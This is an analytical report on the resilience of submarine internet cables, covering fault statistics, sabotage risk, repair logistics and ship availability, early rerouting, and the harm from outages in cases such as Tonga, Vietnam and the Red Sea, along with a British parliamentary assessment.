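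Even if all three premises were true, the conclusion would not follow. Premise 1 describes faults spread across the year and around the world, while premise 3 concerns only their number. The argument also has to assume that faults from an attack would occur independently of one another, as accidents usually do, and this assumption is its weakest point.

The accident record itself contains evidence against independence. If faults were independent and equally likely on any day, the chance of exactly *k* faults in one day would follow the Poisson distribution, the standard formula for counts of unrelated events:

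$$P(k) = \frac{\lambda^{k} e^{-\lambda}}{k!}$$

Here *λ* is the average number of faults per day, which is about 0.55 at 200 faults a year. The formula predicts three or more faults on about seven days a year, and five or more on one day a decade. It predicts 13 or more in a day about once in 70 billion years.

In 2006, the Pingtung earthquake off southern Taiwan caused 13 cable faults within hours, according to the ITU. A model that treats cable faults as independent fails here because a single event caused all of them. Earthquakes usually break cables by triggering underwater landslides or turbidity currents (fast flows of sediment-filled water that run down the slope), and only rarely by moving the ground beneath the cables.

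The 1929 Grand Banks earthquake off Newfoundland triggered a turbidity current that, according to the ITU, severed 11 of the 13 transatlantic telegraph cables. Other histories commonly give 12 broken cables, but by either count a single event cut most of the network.

The network recovered after both earthquakes, which is evidence that a cluster of faults need not be a lasting disaster. But each earthquake damaged one region and left cables and ships elsewhere untouched. A state could also time an attack to coincide with a crisis, when other services are already under strain. Recovery from these earthquakes is therefore better evidence about an attack than the weekly average is, but it is still incomplete.

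The argument does support a weaker conclusion, that well-connected regions can absorb occasional, scattered sabotage in peacetime. Two Baltic cables broke in November 2024, and governments investigated the breaks as possible sabotage. The ICPC reports that service continued and that ships repaired both cables within two weeks.

### Common risks and severe risks

The industry bases its policy advice on its fault statistics. The ICPC tells governments to focus on "statistically significant risks where action can most effectively reduce damage", which in practice means fishing and anchors. It estimates that deliberate damage and incidents whose intent nobody can verify together account for less than 1% of faults each year, at most one or two. Like TeleGeography, it argues that protecting cables against accidents also helps against sabotage. It adds that better anchoring practice would reduce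 accidents, which would make deliberate damage harder to disguise.

The Joint Committee on the National Security Strategy agreed that Britain copes well with everyday cable breaks, and ISPreview's *Cross-Party Inquiry Finds UK Unprepared for Attacks on Subsea Fibre Cables* (2025) quotes its praise for the country's "good repair processes". But the committee considered peacetime accidents weak evidence about a crisis, and Telco Magazine's *Why Subsea Cable Risks Threaten UK Critical Sectors* quotes it as saying that a focus on fishing accidents is "no longer good enough". According to Computer Weekly, the committee could no longer rule out an attack on British infrastructure in a crisis and doubted that the UK could prevent one or recover in an acceptable time.

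The committee has the stronger argument about a crisis. Expected harm is the frequency of an event multiplied by the harm each time, and fault statistics measure only how often cables break. Ranking risks by frequency alone would be reasonable only if every fault did about the same damage, but a single break with good alternatives does far less than several breaks at once.

The low figure for sabotage is also weaker evidence than it appears. The ICPC believes there has been no verified case of state sabotage of cables since the Second World War, but it calls that belief anecdotal and has no data on the question. Even if it is right, 80 years without a case is statistically compatible with a yearly chance of nearly 4%, assuming the chance is the same every year, which it almost certainly is not. Deliberate cutting has happened mostly in wartime, so an average over peaceful decades underestimates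 the risk in a war. The United States cut cables in the Spanish-American War, British forces cut German cables in 1914, and German submarines cut Allied ones in 1917 and 1918.

None of this means the danger has grown, and Govella argues that the risks to cables have changed much less than people's understanding of them. Govella sorts risks by whether they are natural or man-made and whether they arise in routine or exceptional circumstances. Trawling is a routine man-made risk, and sabotage is an exceptional one. Govella finds that concern about exceptional man-made risks has always risen and fallen with international events, shifting from a rival superpower in the Cold War to terrorists later.

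Govella describes the current wave of concern as a case of securitisation, in which people persuade others that an issue is a threat to survival and needs extraordinary measures. Rivalry between the United States and China drives it, and cable companies, which once relied on obscurity for protection, contributed by asking governments for more attention and money. Governments and investors have begun to redirect new cables in response to this change in perception.

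The fault record supports Govella on routine risks, since the annual total has been stable for over a decade. It can neither confirm nor refute the argument about sabotage. If deliberate damage had risen from one fault a year to ten, the total could still lie between 150 and 200. Worsening rivalry can also raise the risk itself, because it gives states more reason to use an ability they already had. Recorded Future takes that view, and the disagreement is about what governments intend, which fault counts cannot measure.

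## How repair works and what automation could speed up

Where rerouting cannot make up for the loss of a cable, the time a repair takes sets the length of the outage, so repair speed limits the harm an attacker could do. The ITU divides a repair into seven phases:

| Phase | What happens | Usual duration |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Detection and location | Engineers on shore test the line to find the fault | 1–3 days |
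| 2. Mobilisation | The repair company assigns a ship, plans the work, loads spares and applies for permits | 3–5 days |
| 3. Transit | The ship sails to the fault | 2–5 days |
| 4. Recovery | The crew find the cable, raise it and cut out the damaged part | Hours to several days |
| 5. Jointing | Specialists splice in new cable | 1–3 days |
| 6. Relaying and burial | The crew lower the cable and bury it again | 1–2 days |
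| 7. Final tests | Engineers check the signal and restore service | Under 1 day |

Automation could shorten the phases of repair that mostly involve handling information, but it can do much less for those that involve moving ships, cable and people.

### What software and machines could shorten

Operators learn of most faults immediately, but locating them takes longer. To find a break in a fibre, engineers send a pulse of light down it and time the echo. Light travels about 200 kilometres through glass in a millisecond, so if the echo returns after one millisecond, the break is 100 kilometres away. A shunt fault may leave the fibres intact, so engineers estimate its position from electrical measurements. In a cable with several branches, the estimate can be off by kilometres. The ITU says that accuracy depends heavily on the expertise of the staff, so software trained on past faults could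 help most where experts are scarce.

Distributed acoustic sensing, which uses an optical fibre as a long row of vibration sensors, could locate a cable fault sooner. *Situational Awareness for Proactive Rerouting* (Liwång, Frisk and Kindgren, 2026) cites tests that covered up to 50 kilometres with sensing points as little as one metre apart. That range covers coastal stretches where anchors and nets do much of the damage, but it does not reach mid-ocean. Two speakers on a panel at the 2026 Porto summit said that cost, complex data and strict reliability requirements remain major barriers, especially for shorter cables (Digital Watch, *Experts call for better protection of submarine internet cables*).

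Mobilisation probably offers the largest time savings, and it could physically take less than the three to five days in the table. Alasdair Wilkie of the Atlantic maintenance agreement told the Joint Committee on the National Security Strategy that Atlantic repair contracts require a ship to leave port within 24 hours of the cable owner's call. According to the ITU, repair companies already combine maps, ship tracking and weather forecasts to schedule their ships. Software could also update the schedule after each new fault and check which depot holds the right spares.

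The ITU suggests that governments ask for only essential information in permit applications, such as the applicant, the cable, the approximate location, the repair method, the ship and crew, the dates and an emergency contact plan. An AI agent with access to the operator's records could fill in such forms for several government departments within minutes and chase the replies. But it could not speed up officials' decisions, which are usually the slow part.

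Software cannot supply missing spares. Replacement cable and repeaters must match the original system, and a custom part can take several months to make, sometimes over a year. Wilkie said that Atlantic owners hold far more spare cable than they need, but the ITU finds that many operators in emerging markets hold too little.

Transit time depends almost entirely on where the ship starts. Wilkie gave a ship's speed as roughly 12 knots, or about 530 kilometres a day, so a fault 5,000 kilometres from port is more than nine days away. Better forecasts can help a ship avoid storms but cannot make it much faster, so stationing it nearby saves far more time. In the Yokohama Zone, a maintenance agreement covering much of East Asia, standby ships usually reach a fault within 24 to 48 hours, compared with five to seven days for ships not stationed in advance.

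Once on site, the crew look for the cable by dragging a hooked tool called a grapnel across the seabed or sending down a remotely operated vehicle. Rough ground or deep burial can mean several attempts. After the 2011 earthquake off Japan, one crew needed more than ten days to recover a cable and had to abandon 42 kilometres of it. A self-steering vehicle could in principle survey the site before the repair ship arrives, but someone has to launch it from a nearby boat or port. Liwång and colleagues describe such vehicles as slow, with sensors that reach at most 100 metres, and consider them useful for regular inspections but not for responding to an incident in progress.

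Jointing is the hardest phase to automate. Jointers splice the fibres one by one or in groups, rebuild the casing and test the result, while the ship holds its position for 24 hours or more per joint. The ITU reports that digital X-ray machines and faster splicing help, but newer cables contain more fibres and take longer to join. Jointers must requalify every two years, and fewer than 1,000 people worldwide hold the full qualification for the universal joint, a standard design that connects cables from different manufacturers. Rough seas also stop the work because splicing on deck becomes unsafe, and crews may wait for weeks in typhoon or monsoon seasons.

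Self-steering vehicles could rebury the cable with fewer pilots, but the ship and a guard boat would still have to stay until the cable is safe. The final tests take less than a day, so automating them would save little time.

Some repairs do not need a cable ship. In February 2023, a container ship dragged its anchor and cut four cables off southern China, in water too shallow for a conventional repair ship. The repair company had a list of suitable local vessels ready and found a barge within hours. The barge reached the site a week after the damage, and all four cables were working within three weeks. The company saved time by preparing the list and a contract in advance, without new technology.

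### Why repairs now start later

Repair commencement time is the sum of detection, mobilisation and transit times. These stages usually take 1–3, 3–5 and 2–5 days respectively, or 6–13 days in total. The UK average of about 8 days falls within that range, but the worldwide mean rose from under 20 days in 2012 to over 50 in 2024, according to ICPC data in the ITU report.

The ITU's transit times may be too short. *The Future of Submarine Cable Maintenance* (Constable, Mauldin and Burdette, 2025) cites an ICPC average transit time of seven to eight days. That raises the total to 11 to 16 days, which still leaves more than a month unexplained.

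The ITU attributes the rise mainly to permits. It reasons that something other than workload must have slowed the start of repairs, because the number of repairs and the number of repair ships both stayed stable. There is plenty of evidence that permits cause delay. Under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, a coastal state has full sovereignty up to 12 nautical miles from its coastal baseline and can set conditions on repairs there. Its powers over cable maintenance are limited further out, but many states require permits there too. Some also apply cabotage laws, which reserve domestic shipping for national vessels, so a foreign repair ship needs a waiver or even a new flag. India requires companies to post a bond. Wilkie said that Canada can take weeks to approve a repair and that Spain and Portugal have become very slow.

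Other governments have shown that permits can be quick. Singapore's port authority cut its approval time for repairs from a week to three to five working days. The UK, the Netherlands and South Africa authorise repair ships in advance, and Australia uses a notification system. The UK's eight-day average suggests that advance authorisation works, but the UK also has repair ships close by and few faults, so permits cannot fully explain the difference from the world average.

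The argument from elimination also has a gap, because a stable total can hide a shift of work from regions with idle ships to regions with busy ones. Andy Palmer-Felgate of the ICPC told the Porto panel that faults have moved from Europe and the Atlantic towards Asia. Constable and colleagues found that just over half of all repairs take place in Southeast Asia, where ships are often busy more than 80 or 90% of the time and faults queue for repair.

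A textbook model shows why that matters. Suppose one ship serves a region, faults arrive at random and the length of each job varies at random. If *ρ* is the share of time that the ship is busy and *S* is the average length of a job, the average wait for the ship is

$$W = \frac{\rho}{1-\rho}\,S$$

With ten-day repairs, the wait is 15 days if the ship is busy 60% of the time and 57 days if it is busy 85% of the time. If two such ships share one queue, the two-ship version of the formula gives about 6 and 26 days. Real regions are more complicated, because owners can postpone minor repairs or hire another ship, but this steep rise in waiting time is why Constable and colleagues plan for ships to be busy no more than 60% of the time.

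Perfect fault location would directly save at most three of the 50 days. But accurate location also shortens the search at sea, and in a busy region each day of ship time saved shortens the wait for every owner in the queue. In the model, if jobs took nine days instead of ten, the ship that was busy 85% of the time would be busy 76.5% of the time, and the average wait would fall from 57 days to 29.

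Ship location adds to both delays. According to the ITU, a ship can often reach a fault in the North Atlantic in three to five days, while some remote regions wait 10 to 14 days or more. Ships also give priority to busy commercial routes when several cables need repair at once, so remote places can wait longest.

The worldwide mean wait for repairs to begin does not measure how long customers go without service. About half of all faults are shunt faults, and engineers can often keep traffic flowing despite them by feeding power from both ends of the cable. Owners may let such repairs wait, which probably raises the mean. The mean can also hide a wide spread. If half of all repairs began after a 15-day wait, the other half would need to wait 85 days on average to give a mean of 50. A few extreme cases do not explain the rise in the mean. Three Red Sea repairs in 2024 waited about five months,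 but in a year with 200 repairs, three waits of 150 days instead of 20 would add only about two days to the mean.

No public source shows how much of the delay comes from permits, queues, distance or deliberate postponement. The evidence supports calling permits a major cause, but not the only one.

### Twenty-two ships or sixty-two

Published counts of the repair fleet range from about 20 to about 70, mainly because they cover different things. *Who Repairs the Internet in Wartime?* (Nikolich and Gallo, 2026) gives one of the lower figures.

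| Source | Number of ships | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| ITU | About 70 | Ships technically able to repair cables |
| Constable and colleagues | 62 | Ships that lay or repair telecommunications cables, without Russian ships and shallow-water barges |
| ITU | 20–25 | Ships dedicated to repair or on long charter for it |
| Nikolich and Gallo | About 22 | Ships equipped for repair |
| Constable and colleagues | 19 | Ships under contract only for maintenance |

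The ITU also lists the ships in each maintenance agreement, using data from S.B. Submarine Systems, a repair company in Shanghai. The list totals 22 ships if those with part-year contracts count as fractions, and 24 if each counts as one. The lower figures therefore cover the ships that owners have paid to keep available. The higher ones include ships that could help if their operators released them from other work.

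Wilkie told the committee that any ship able to install a cable can repair one. But Mick McGovern of Alcatel Submarine Networks, which runs both kinds of ship, said that installation ships are committed to contracts and that moving them to repairs would not be profitable. A boom in construction may make moving them harder. Tinsley (2026), in *Maritime Market*, reports a major expansion in purpose-built cable layers, driven by demand for power and telecommunications cables. Many of these ships are not part of the telecommunications repair market, so the expansion does not solve that market's shortage of ships.

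Maintenance agreements follow two models. In a consortium agreement, owners pay a fixed yearly charge based on the length of their cable in the region, plus the running costs of each repair. If one owner retires a cable, the others' charges rise. In a private agreement, each owner negotiates its own price, and the repair company bears the risk of cables being retired. The consortium model began in the Atlantic in 1965, and private agreements became serious competitors around 2015. Many regions have both, and large owners often use both.

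The ITU rates private agreements as faster and consortium agreements as less exposed to the loss of any one ship, but Constable and colleagues found no significant difference in performance between the two types. Their evidence is better because they had data on repairs and ship use from most agreements, although those running the two Asian consortium agreements declined to share theirs. The type of contract therefore seems to matter less than the number and position of the ships.

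When several cables fail together, McGovern said, repair companies first fix those that have lost all their traffic, then go in the order the owners called, unless the owners agree to swap. Wilkie added that an island's only cable may go first. Wilkie also said that the British government does not help decide the order, but that the industry would discuss it.

Members of one maintenance agreement can also borrow ships from another. In 2013, a cable failed in Southeast Asia while all the local ships were busy, and a ship came from the Yokohama Zone under a mutual assistance arrangement. The ITU says such borrowing typically cuts waiting times by 10 to 14 days. Like the shared queue in the model, it saves time without adding a ship, but it works only if the neighbouring region has one free.

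### The fleet and its workload to 2040

Constable and colleagues expect companies to lay 1.6 million kilometres of new cable between 2026 and 2040 and to retire about 850,000. Cable in service would grow by 48%, from 1.6 million to 2.4 million kilometres. They expect annual repairs to rise by 36%, to 287 in 2040.

The forecast multiplies the cable length in each region by its recent fault rate, which is assumed to fall by 5% every five years, to estimate the number of repairs. If cable length grew equally in all regions, repairs would rise by about 27%. The forecast rise is higher because much of the growth is in regions where cables often break.

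The forecast may be too high. Repairs stayed level between 2015 and 2024 while the network grew, so the worldwide fault rate fell by roughly 4% a year. The model assumes a fall of about 1% a year. If the old trend continued, there would be fewer repairs in 2040 than now. Constable and colleagues chose a cautious figure partly because regional data for 2020 to 2024 showed no clear decline. They also could not model the retirement of the few cables that fail most often, which could cut repairs considerably.

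The forecast for the ships is more certain because their ages are known. By 2040, 64% of maintenance ships will be near the end of a 40-year service life, compared with 47% of all cable ships. The study estimates that 15 will need replacing, 13 of them by 2035, and that Asia may need up to five more. *The Regulatory and Geopolitical Environment of Cable Faults and Maintenance* (Burdette, 2025) puts the total cost at roughly $3 billion. Ships can serve longer than 40 years, and two recently retired after 41 and 42. But old ships spend more time in dry dock, which the ITU says cuts their availability by 15 to 20%.

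Short contracts help explain why owners keep old ships. The Yokohama Zone began in 1997 with a 15-year contract, which made lenders willing to finance new ships. Later contracts lasted five years, and shipowners put off modernising. Replacing staff may take even longer than replacing ships. Wilkie estimated that a repair ship takes three years to build and the people who run it take about ten years to train.

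### Who would repair cables in a conflict

Repair ships are civilian, and their crews and insurers can refuse to enter a war zone. When three cables in the Red Sea were damaged in 2024, after a missile strike on a ship, McGovern's company had no insurance to send its ships there. Another repair provider negotiated for five months to gain access, and restoring the cables took two more months. In the Baltic, which was not a war zone, McGovern's company worked closely with the Finnish government and navy to repair two cables.

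Wilkie said in June 2025 that the Atlantic agreement's ships would not enter a war zone without military assistance, and the witnesses confirmed that there was no system for protecting them. McGovern pointed out that a ship stays almost still for two to three days during a repair. Automation could shorten that time only a little, because jointing needs people on a stable deck. Providing an escort and deciding who pays for the risk would do more to speed up repairs in a war zone.

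A ship's flag doesn't reliably show who controls the ship. Wilkie's agreement uses two British-flagged ships with mostly British officers and Filipino crew. The ships belong to a Singaporean company and previously belonged to an American one. This mixture works well in peacetime, but in a war the flag state's government, the owner's government, the insurer and the crew could each affect whether a ship sails.

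Nikolich and Gallo worry most about a rival controlling repair ships. One of the three repair operators in the Yokohama Zone is S.B. Submarine Systems, whose majority owner belongs to a Chinese state telecommunications group. S.B. Submarine Systems has repaired cables belonging to Google and Meta. Nikolich and Gallo argue that the United States could not count on the company's ships in a conflict over Taiwan, since China could keep them in port. Japanese and Korean companies also provide ships in the zone, so repairs could continue without the Chinese ones, but the remaining ships would have more work and might have to operate in a war zone.

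The US Navy retired its own cable ship, the *Zeus*, in 2025. The government now relies on the Cable Security Fleet, a programme that supports privately owned, American-flagged ships. Nikolich and Gallo want a federal authority with emergency powers to decide which cables are repaired first. It would set the order among American priorities, but would not by itself give a ship access to another country's waters.

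Constable and colleagues suggest that excluding rival ships in advance might also prompt Chinese owners to take their cables out of shared agreements and use their own ships. In a consortium, the remaining owners would then pay more for the same standby fleet. Each side would depend less on the other but have fewer ships available after an ordinary earthquake.

### Rerouting before a cable fails

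Rerouting traffic is faster than repairing the cable, but routers start it only after a fault. Liwång and colleagues ask what an operator would need to know to reroute traffic earlier, when a threat to the cable first appears.

They take the position of a company that runs one cable and examine eight kinds of information, ranging from data produced by the cable's own equipment to military intelligence. They judge each by whether it helps the operator anticipate a threat, respond to it or learn from it.

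- The cable's technical status shows at once that it has failed and where, but gives no warning.
- Sensors in the cable's own fibres can detect activity nearby, so they contribute most to early rerouting.
- Ship tracking helps when operators combine it with underwater data. On its own it would raise many false alarms, because most unusual ship movements never affect a cable.
- Inspections, military intelligence and reports of cyber threats help operators to prepare, but are too slow or too general to show that a particular cable is about to fail.
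- Information about the alternative routes, and about which services society most needs, tells the operator whether moving the traffic is worthwhile.

Automation could help most with the sensor data. Researchers have already built systems that pick out unusual ship movements, but Liwång and colleagues say operators also need software to classify underwater events. Such software would have to distinguish an anchor moving towards the cable from harmless sounds, which are far more common.

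False alarms matter because moving traffic has a cost. A standard rule from decision theory gives the break-even point. Let *C* be the cost of moving the traffic early, *L* the loss that the early move would prevent and *p* the probability that the cable is about to fail. Moving early is worthwhile if

$$p > \frac{C}{L}$$

If moving a bank's payment traffic costs $1,000 and prevents a $50,000 loss from a brief interruption, the bank should move it when the chance of failure is above 2%. A video service that would lose only $500 should wait for the cable to fail and let the routers respond. This fits Liwång and colleagues' conclusion that early rerouting is worthwhile only in specific situations and for a limited amount of important data.

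Operators should also limit how much traffic they move to satellites, because satellites have small capacity and overloading them would slow the services that most need protection. Anchors cannot damage satellites, but jamming, bad weather and cyberattacks can disrupt them. More automation can create a shared risk, since many networks use the same management software. Liwång and colleagues warn that a compromise of that software could affect a large part of society, so operators need a way to take back manual control.

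Their study is conceptual and does not test its ranking of information on real incidents or estimate the costs, so it cannot show how much earlier an operator would act or how many outages would be shorter. It does identify an obstacle that better sensors cannot remove, which is that the armed forces may know of a threat and the government may know which services are critical, while a private company controls the traffic. Liwång and colleagues conclude that an operator can contribute fully in a crisis only if the state treats it as part of national defence and gives it the intelligence it needs. The state would then have to trust some of its most sensitive information to a commercial company, often one with foreign owners and customers.

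## How much harm a disruption does

The harm from a disruption depends on how much capacity is missing after rerouting, how long the shortage lasts, and how much essential services depend on the link. A two-month repair can pass unnoticed in one country but leave another unable to receive money from abroad. Recorded Future names low redundancy, clustered routes and scarce repair ships as the factors that make a serious outage more likely. That list covers capacity and duration but leaves out dependence, which largely determines how an outage affects people.

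### Five levels of harm

| Level | What happens |
|---|---|
| Slower service | Traffic still gets through, but with delays |
| Partial outage | Some places or services lose their connection while others keep theirs |
| Isolation | A place loses nearly all its links to the outside world |
| National catastrophe | Essential services fail across a country, with many deaths or very large economic losses |
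| Global catastrophe | Failures in many countries add up to millions of deaths or trillions of dollars in losses |

The first three levels describe the connection, and the last two describe the consequences for people. A country can therefore be isolated without a catastrophe, as Tonga was.

The British government's National Risk Register, its public list of serious risks, gives figures for national levels of harm. In the 2023 edition, a catastrophic risk meant over 1,000 deaths or costs of tens of billions of pounds (ITPro's *Threat of cyber attacks to national security*). In the 2026 edition, a moderate risk means up to 200 deaths and costs in the hundreds of millions (Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK's National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings*). There is no official threshold for a global catastrophe, but Nick Bostrom and Milan Ćirković suggested in *Global Catastrophic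 Risks* (2008) that 10 million deaths or $10 trillion in losses would clearly qualify.

A simple ratio measures the missing capacity:

$$\text{shortfall} = 1 - \frac{\text{surviving capacity}}{\text{normal traffic}}$$

If the surviving capacity exceeds normal traffic, the shortfall is zero. After one ordinary fault, the shortfall is about 2% in the imaginary ten-cable country (90 units of capacity for 92 of traffic) and 100% in the one-cable country. The same shortfall can do very different amounts of harm, depending on which services it interrupts. A country may get through a large shortfall fairly well if operators slow down video and protect payments, but a small shortfall is serious if it stops hospital systems.

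Harm also grows unevenly over time. A shop can take cash for a day, and a clinic can write notes on paper for a week. Harm grows faster when such workarounds run out, and it may slow again as people set up better ones.

### Tonga, with and without an eruption

An undersea volcano erupted near Tonga on 15 January 2022 and broke the only cable linking the country to the rest of the world. Tonga was without the cable for five weeks and three days. Schia, Gjesvik and Rødningen (2022), in *Loss of Tonga's telecommunication*, call the outage a unique natural experiment in how losing data flows affects a society.

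At first, nobody abroad knew how bad the damage was, so Australian and New Zealand air force crews flew over the islands to find out. Tongan officials struggled to reach one another and the emergency services. Foreign governments, aid bodies and satellite companies sent phones and dishes, but satellites never supplied more than 12.5% of the capacity the country needed.

The blackout also stopped many Tongans abroad from sending money home. BBC's *Tonga* puts these remittances at about $190 million in 2019, equal to 40% of the country's GDP and 30% of household consumption. At that rate, the 38-day blackout could have delayed at most about $20 million. Relatives could send much of it later, so the permanent loss was probably smaller, but late money could not buy water in the first week after the tsunami. Schia and colleagues note that women suffered most from the delay because many rely on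 remittances when prices rise in a crisis.

It is hard to say how much of Tonga's hardship came from the broken cable, because the eruption did other damage too. Interconnected Risks' *Tonga volcano eruption* puts the damage at $90.4 million, or 18.5% of GDP, but that figure also covers the ash, the tsunami and the shock waves.

Tonga's earlier outage in 2019 is a cleaner test because there was no eruption. Two cables failed, and the mobile operator Digicel restored what it called "full service" to its subscribers by buying extra satellite capacity before ships had repaired either cable (APNIC, *What is the cost of relying on a single cable*, 2019). Satellites apparently did much better when only the cables were damaged. The comparison is rough because it relies on Digicel's own account of its service, and APNIC does not report what happened to incomes.

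The 2019 outage did not leave Tonga better prepared. The government signed a long-term contract for backup satellite service, but the deal collapsed in a dispute over money. The government also proposed a cheaper backup cable, but many Tongans doubted its value because they reasonably expected a natural disaster to break both cables.

Tonga's main island got its cable back after 38 days, but the cable to the outer islands took almost 18 months to restore, according to Nikolich and Gallo. Cloudflare's *Internet is back in Tonga after 38 days of outage* reports that 70% of the 105,000 Tongans live on the main island and another 5% on a nearby island that regained service with it. The remaining people, about 26,000, had to keep using temporary satellite links.

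### Vietnam and the Red Sea

Vietnam stayed online even though its repairs took much longer than Tonga's isolation lasted. Five of its international cables were damaged within a short period in early 2023, and full restoration took about nine months. Land cables to neighbouring countries carried some of the traffic in the meantime. The case is good evidence that a long repair need not mean isolation. Nikolich and Gallo give no figures for the capacity Vietnam lost or the delays its users experienced, so we cannot tell from their account how much harm nine months of strained connections did.

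The Red Sea damage of 2024 affected far more traffic. The ITU's *When digital systems fail* (2026) reports that it disrupted 25% of the traffic between Asia and Europe, but does not specify whether data was lost, slowed down or moved to a longer route without most users noticing. In September 2025, further damage in the Red Sea slowed connections in parts of South Asia and the Middle East, and Microsoft warned customers of its Azure cloud service to expect longer delays. In both years most traffic took other routes, so the harm to most users was slower service.

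*Risk Beneath the Waves*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, lists the immediate effects of such damage as slow internet, missed calls and trouble with messaging apps. These are a nuisance for a family with other ways to keep in touch, but much worse for one waiting for money after a tsunami. The Red Sea damage affected vastly more traffic than Tonga's, but Tonga's did more harm to each person affected.

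### An economic model of lost cables

Natural experiments cover few places, so economists have also tried to model the losses. Porcellacchia, Trebesch and Wache (2026) describe *Digital Chokepoints* as the first quantitative analysis of the world's vulnerability to large cable disruptions. It covers the loss of many cables at once, not isolated faults, which operators usually manage.

In their model, firms use data from many countries to produce goods, and the cost of reaching a source is latency, the time data take to travel. Carriers send each flow by the cheapest available path. As a path fills up, it slows down according to

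$$t = t_0\left[1 + 0.24\left(\frac{\text{traffic}}{\text{capacity}}\right)^{2}\right]$$

where *t*₀ is the latency on an empty path. A half-full path is 6% slower than an empty one, a full path is 24% slower, and a path with twice as much traffic as it was built for takes about twice as long. Porcellacchia and colleagues estimated the 0.24 from the daily rhythm of internet use. The route and the equipment are the same at noon and at midnight, so extra delay at busy hours should come from congestion.

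To estimate the harm from a disruption, they remove cables from the model and recompute routes, delays and data use. They then calculate how much worse off each country is.

Removing any single cable causes almost no loss, which fits the industry's experience. Losses become large when many cables in one area fail together, and they are worst for islands and remote economies. When Porcellacchia and colleagues simulate removing all of Taiwan's international cables, its neighbours lose little because they can reroute traffic. Taiwan's loss is severe, even though the simulation gives it access to Starlink, which does not serve the island, and lets satellites carry 1% of the usual traffic. The note to their map puts Taiwan's loss above 2.2 but gives no unit, so the result is more useful for comparing countries than for estimating losses in money.

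The size of every loss in the model depends heavily on the output elasticity of data, which is the percentage rise in output that follows from a 1% rise in the use of data. Economists would usually set it equal to the share of spending that goes on telecommunications, about 0.01. Porcellacchia and colleagues argue that this is too low because it ignores the time workers spend acquiring data. They infer a value of 0.5 from the prices that internet providers charge in markets without competition, and consider anything from 0.31 to 0.59 possible.

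The estimated loss depends heavily on the elasticity chosen. To a first approximation, a disruption that made data 2% more costly to use would cut output by 1% if the elasticity is 0.5, but by 0.02% if it is 0.01. A value of 0.5 also implies that doubling the use of data would raise output by about 40%. That seems high for a whole economy, even if "data" covers all the knowledge firms gather from elsewhere.

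Porcellacchia and colleagues tested the model against measured internet routes. When it predicted that traffic between two cities would use a certain cable, the measurements showed traffic on that cable 30.7% of the time, compared with 3.6% for cables it did not pick. This is decent evidence about where data go, but not about the economic loss when they cannot get there, because no modern economy of any size has lost all its cables.

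The model may also understate some harm. It sorts data by origin rather than purpose, so a lost film and a lost payment order count the same. It also describes an economy that has already adjusted to the disruption, but much of the damage in a real one could come in the first days, when logins fail and nobody knows why.

### Ten trillion dollars a day

Discussions of cable security often give a much simpler figure, the value of the financial transactions that cables carry, most commonly put at $10 trillion a day. Stronge (2023) checked this figure for TeleGeography in *Do $10 Trillion of Financial Transactions Flow Over Submarine Cables Each Day?*, part of a series on industry myths, and concluded that it was true.

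Stronge's evidence comes from SWIFT, the network that banks use to start cross-border payments. In 2004, SWIFT handled 10 million messages a day with an average value of about $500,000, or $5 trillion in total. By 2023 it handled almost 45 million a day. At the same average value, that would be about $22 trillion a day. The average may well have fallen, but SWIFT's daily total would still be at least $10 trillion unless the average were below about $220,000. Other financial networks add to the overall total.

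This is a rough extrapolation from an old average. TeleGeography now uses "more than $12 trillion" for all daily financial transactions. The UK government told the Joint Committee on the National Security Strategy that cables carry $1.5 trillion of cross-border trading a day, 23% of the world's total, which implies a total of about $6.5 trillion. These totals probably cover different transactions, but trillions of dollars a day is the right order of magnitude.

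The $10 trillion daily transactions total is misleading when people use it to estimate the output lost in a day without cables. The world produces about $110 trillion of goods and services a year, or $0.3 trillion a day. The transactions total is over 30 times larger because the same money changes hands many times, mostly in trades between financial firms.

A delayed payment is also not a lost one. If all $10 trillion arrived a day late and interest rates were 5% a year, the lost interest would be

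$$\$10\ \text{trillion} \times \frac{0.05}{365} \approx \$1.4\ \text{billion}$$

or about one seven-thousandth of the headline figure. Interest is not the whole cost, since a firm that misses a payment deadline may default and leave others short of cash. Nobody can read that risk off the value of the transactions, though. It depends on how long the delay lasts, how much cash the firms hold and whether regulators extend the deadlines.

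### The British assessment

The Joint Committee on the National Security Strategy instead examined one country sector by sector. It distinguished minor and moderate damage from a co-ordinated attack that impairs rerouting.

A threat model could use real events in Scotland as examples of moderate damage. In 2012, a cable fault in the north-west Highlands and islands cut phone lines, broadband and cash machines, and people could not call 999, the British emergency number. When a fishing vessel broke cables to Shetland in 2022, card payments failed widely. The Orkney fault of July 2025 took down a hospital switchboard and left some businesses without internet-based systems for days, but 999 calls still worked. All three were partial outages, and whether people could make emergency calls matters more than how many customers were affected.

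No such record exists for a national failure, so the committee relied on expert witnesses.

| Sector | Likely to keep working | At risk |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency services | 999 calls, core health records and ambulance dispatch, which do not depend on foreign systems | Quick access to patient notes, and some police data |
| Communications | Calls within the UK, at least at first | International mobile calls, and websites that need foreign servers |
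| Finance | Some firms' rerouting plans and some offline card payments | Access to international financial networks, and card payments in a long outage |
| Supply chains and transport | No estimate | Food and fuel deliveries, if payments or logins fail, and airport systems |

The range from moderate to catastrophic comes partly from uncertainty about rerouting. Sir Chris Bryant, then the telecoms minister, said that losing most transatlantic cables would cause very significant disruption to the state, but also that traffic would reroute within hours. The harm is probably moderate if traffic does reroute that quickly, but it could be far worse if the remaining routes are too full to carry the diverted traffic.

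Hidden dependence on foreign services widens the range further. Much of what Britons use online is stored inside the country, and the committee cites an Internet Society estimate that 79% of the UK's top 1,000 websites have some form of local access. But a British website may need a foreign service to check a login, take a payment or look up an address in the Domain Name System, the internet's directory. Alex Towers of BT thought that if the directory became hard to reach, sites ending in .com or .eu would suffer quickly and .uk sites would follow before long. Jeremy Steventon-Barnes, the former network executive, warned of cascading failures that could outlast the cable outage.

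Small islands are a poor guide to what a major loss of cables would do to the UK, because they keep most of their data abroad, while the UK has many data centres. Laura Catterick of UK Finance, an industry body, told the committee that a catastrophic loss of cables was highly unlikely and largely untested, and that the financial sector had no overall view of how much it relied on them. *Telecommunications Cables* (Livermore, 2026), a Treasury minister's answer to Parliament, says that the Treasury was still updating its assessment in February 2026.

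The committee called the effects of a co-ordinated attack speculative but "almost certainly highly damaging". The evidence supports its account of the kind of damage better than its near-certainty that the damage would be large. For comparison, the committee cited an air traffic control failure in August 2023 that affected 700,000 passengers and cost about £100 million. That was a serious national disruption, but the threshold for a catastrophe is tens of billions of pounds, hundreds of times more.

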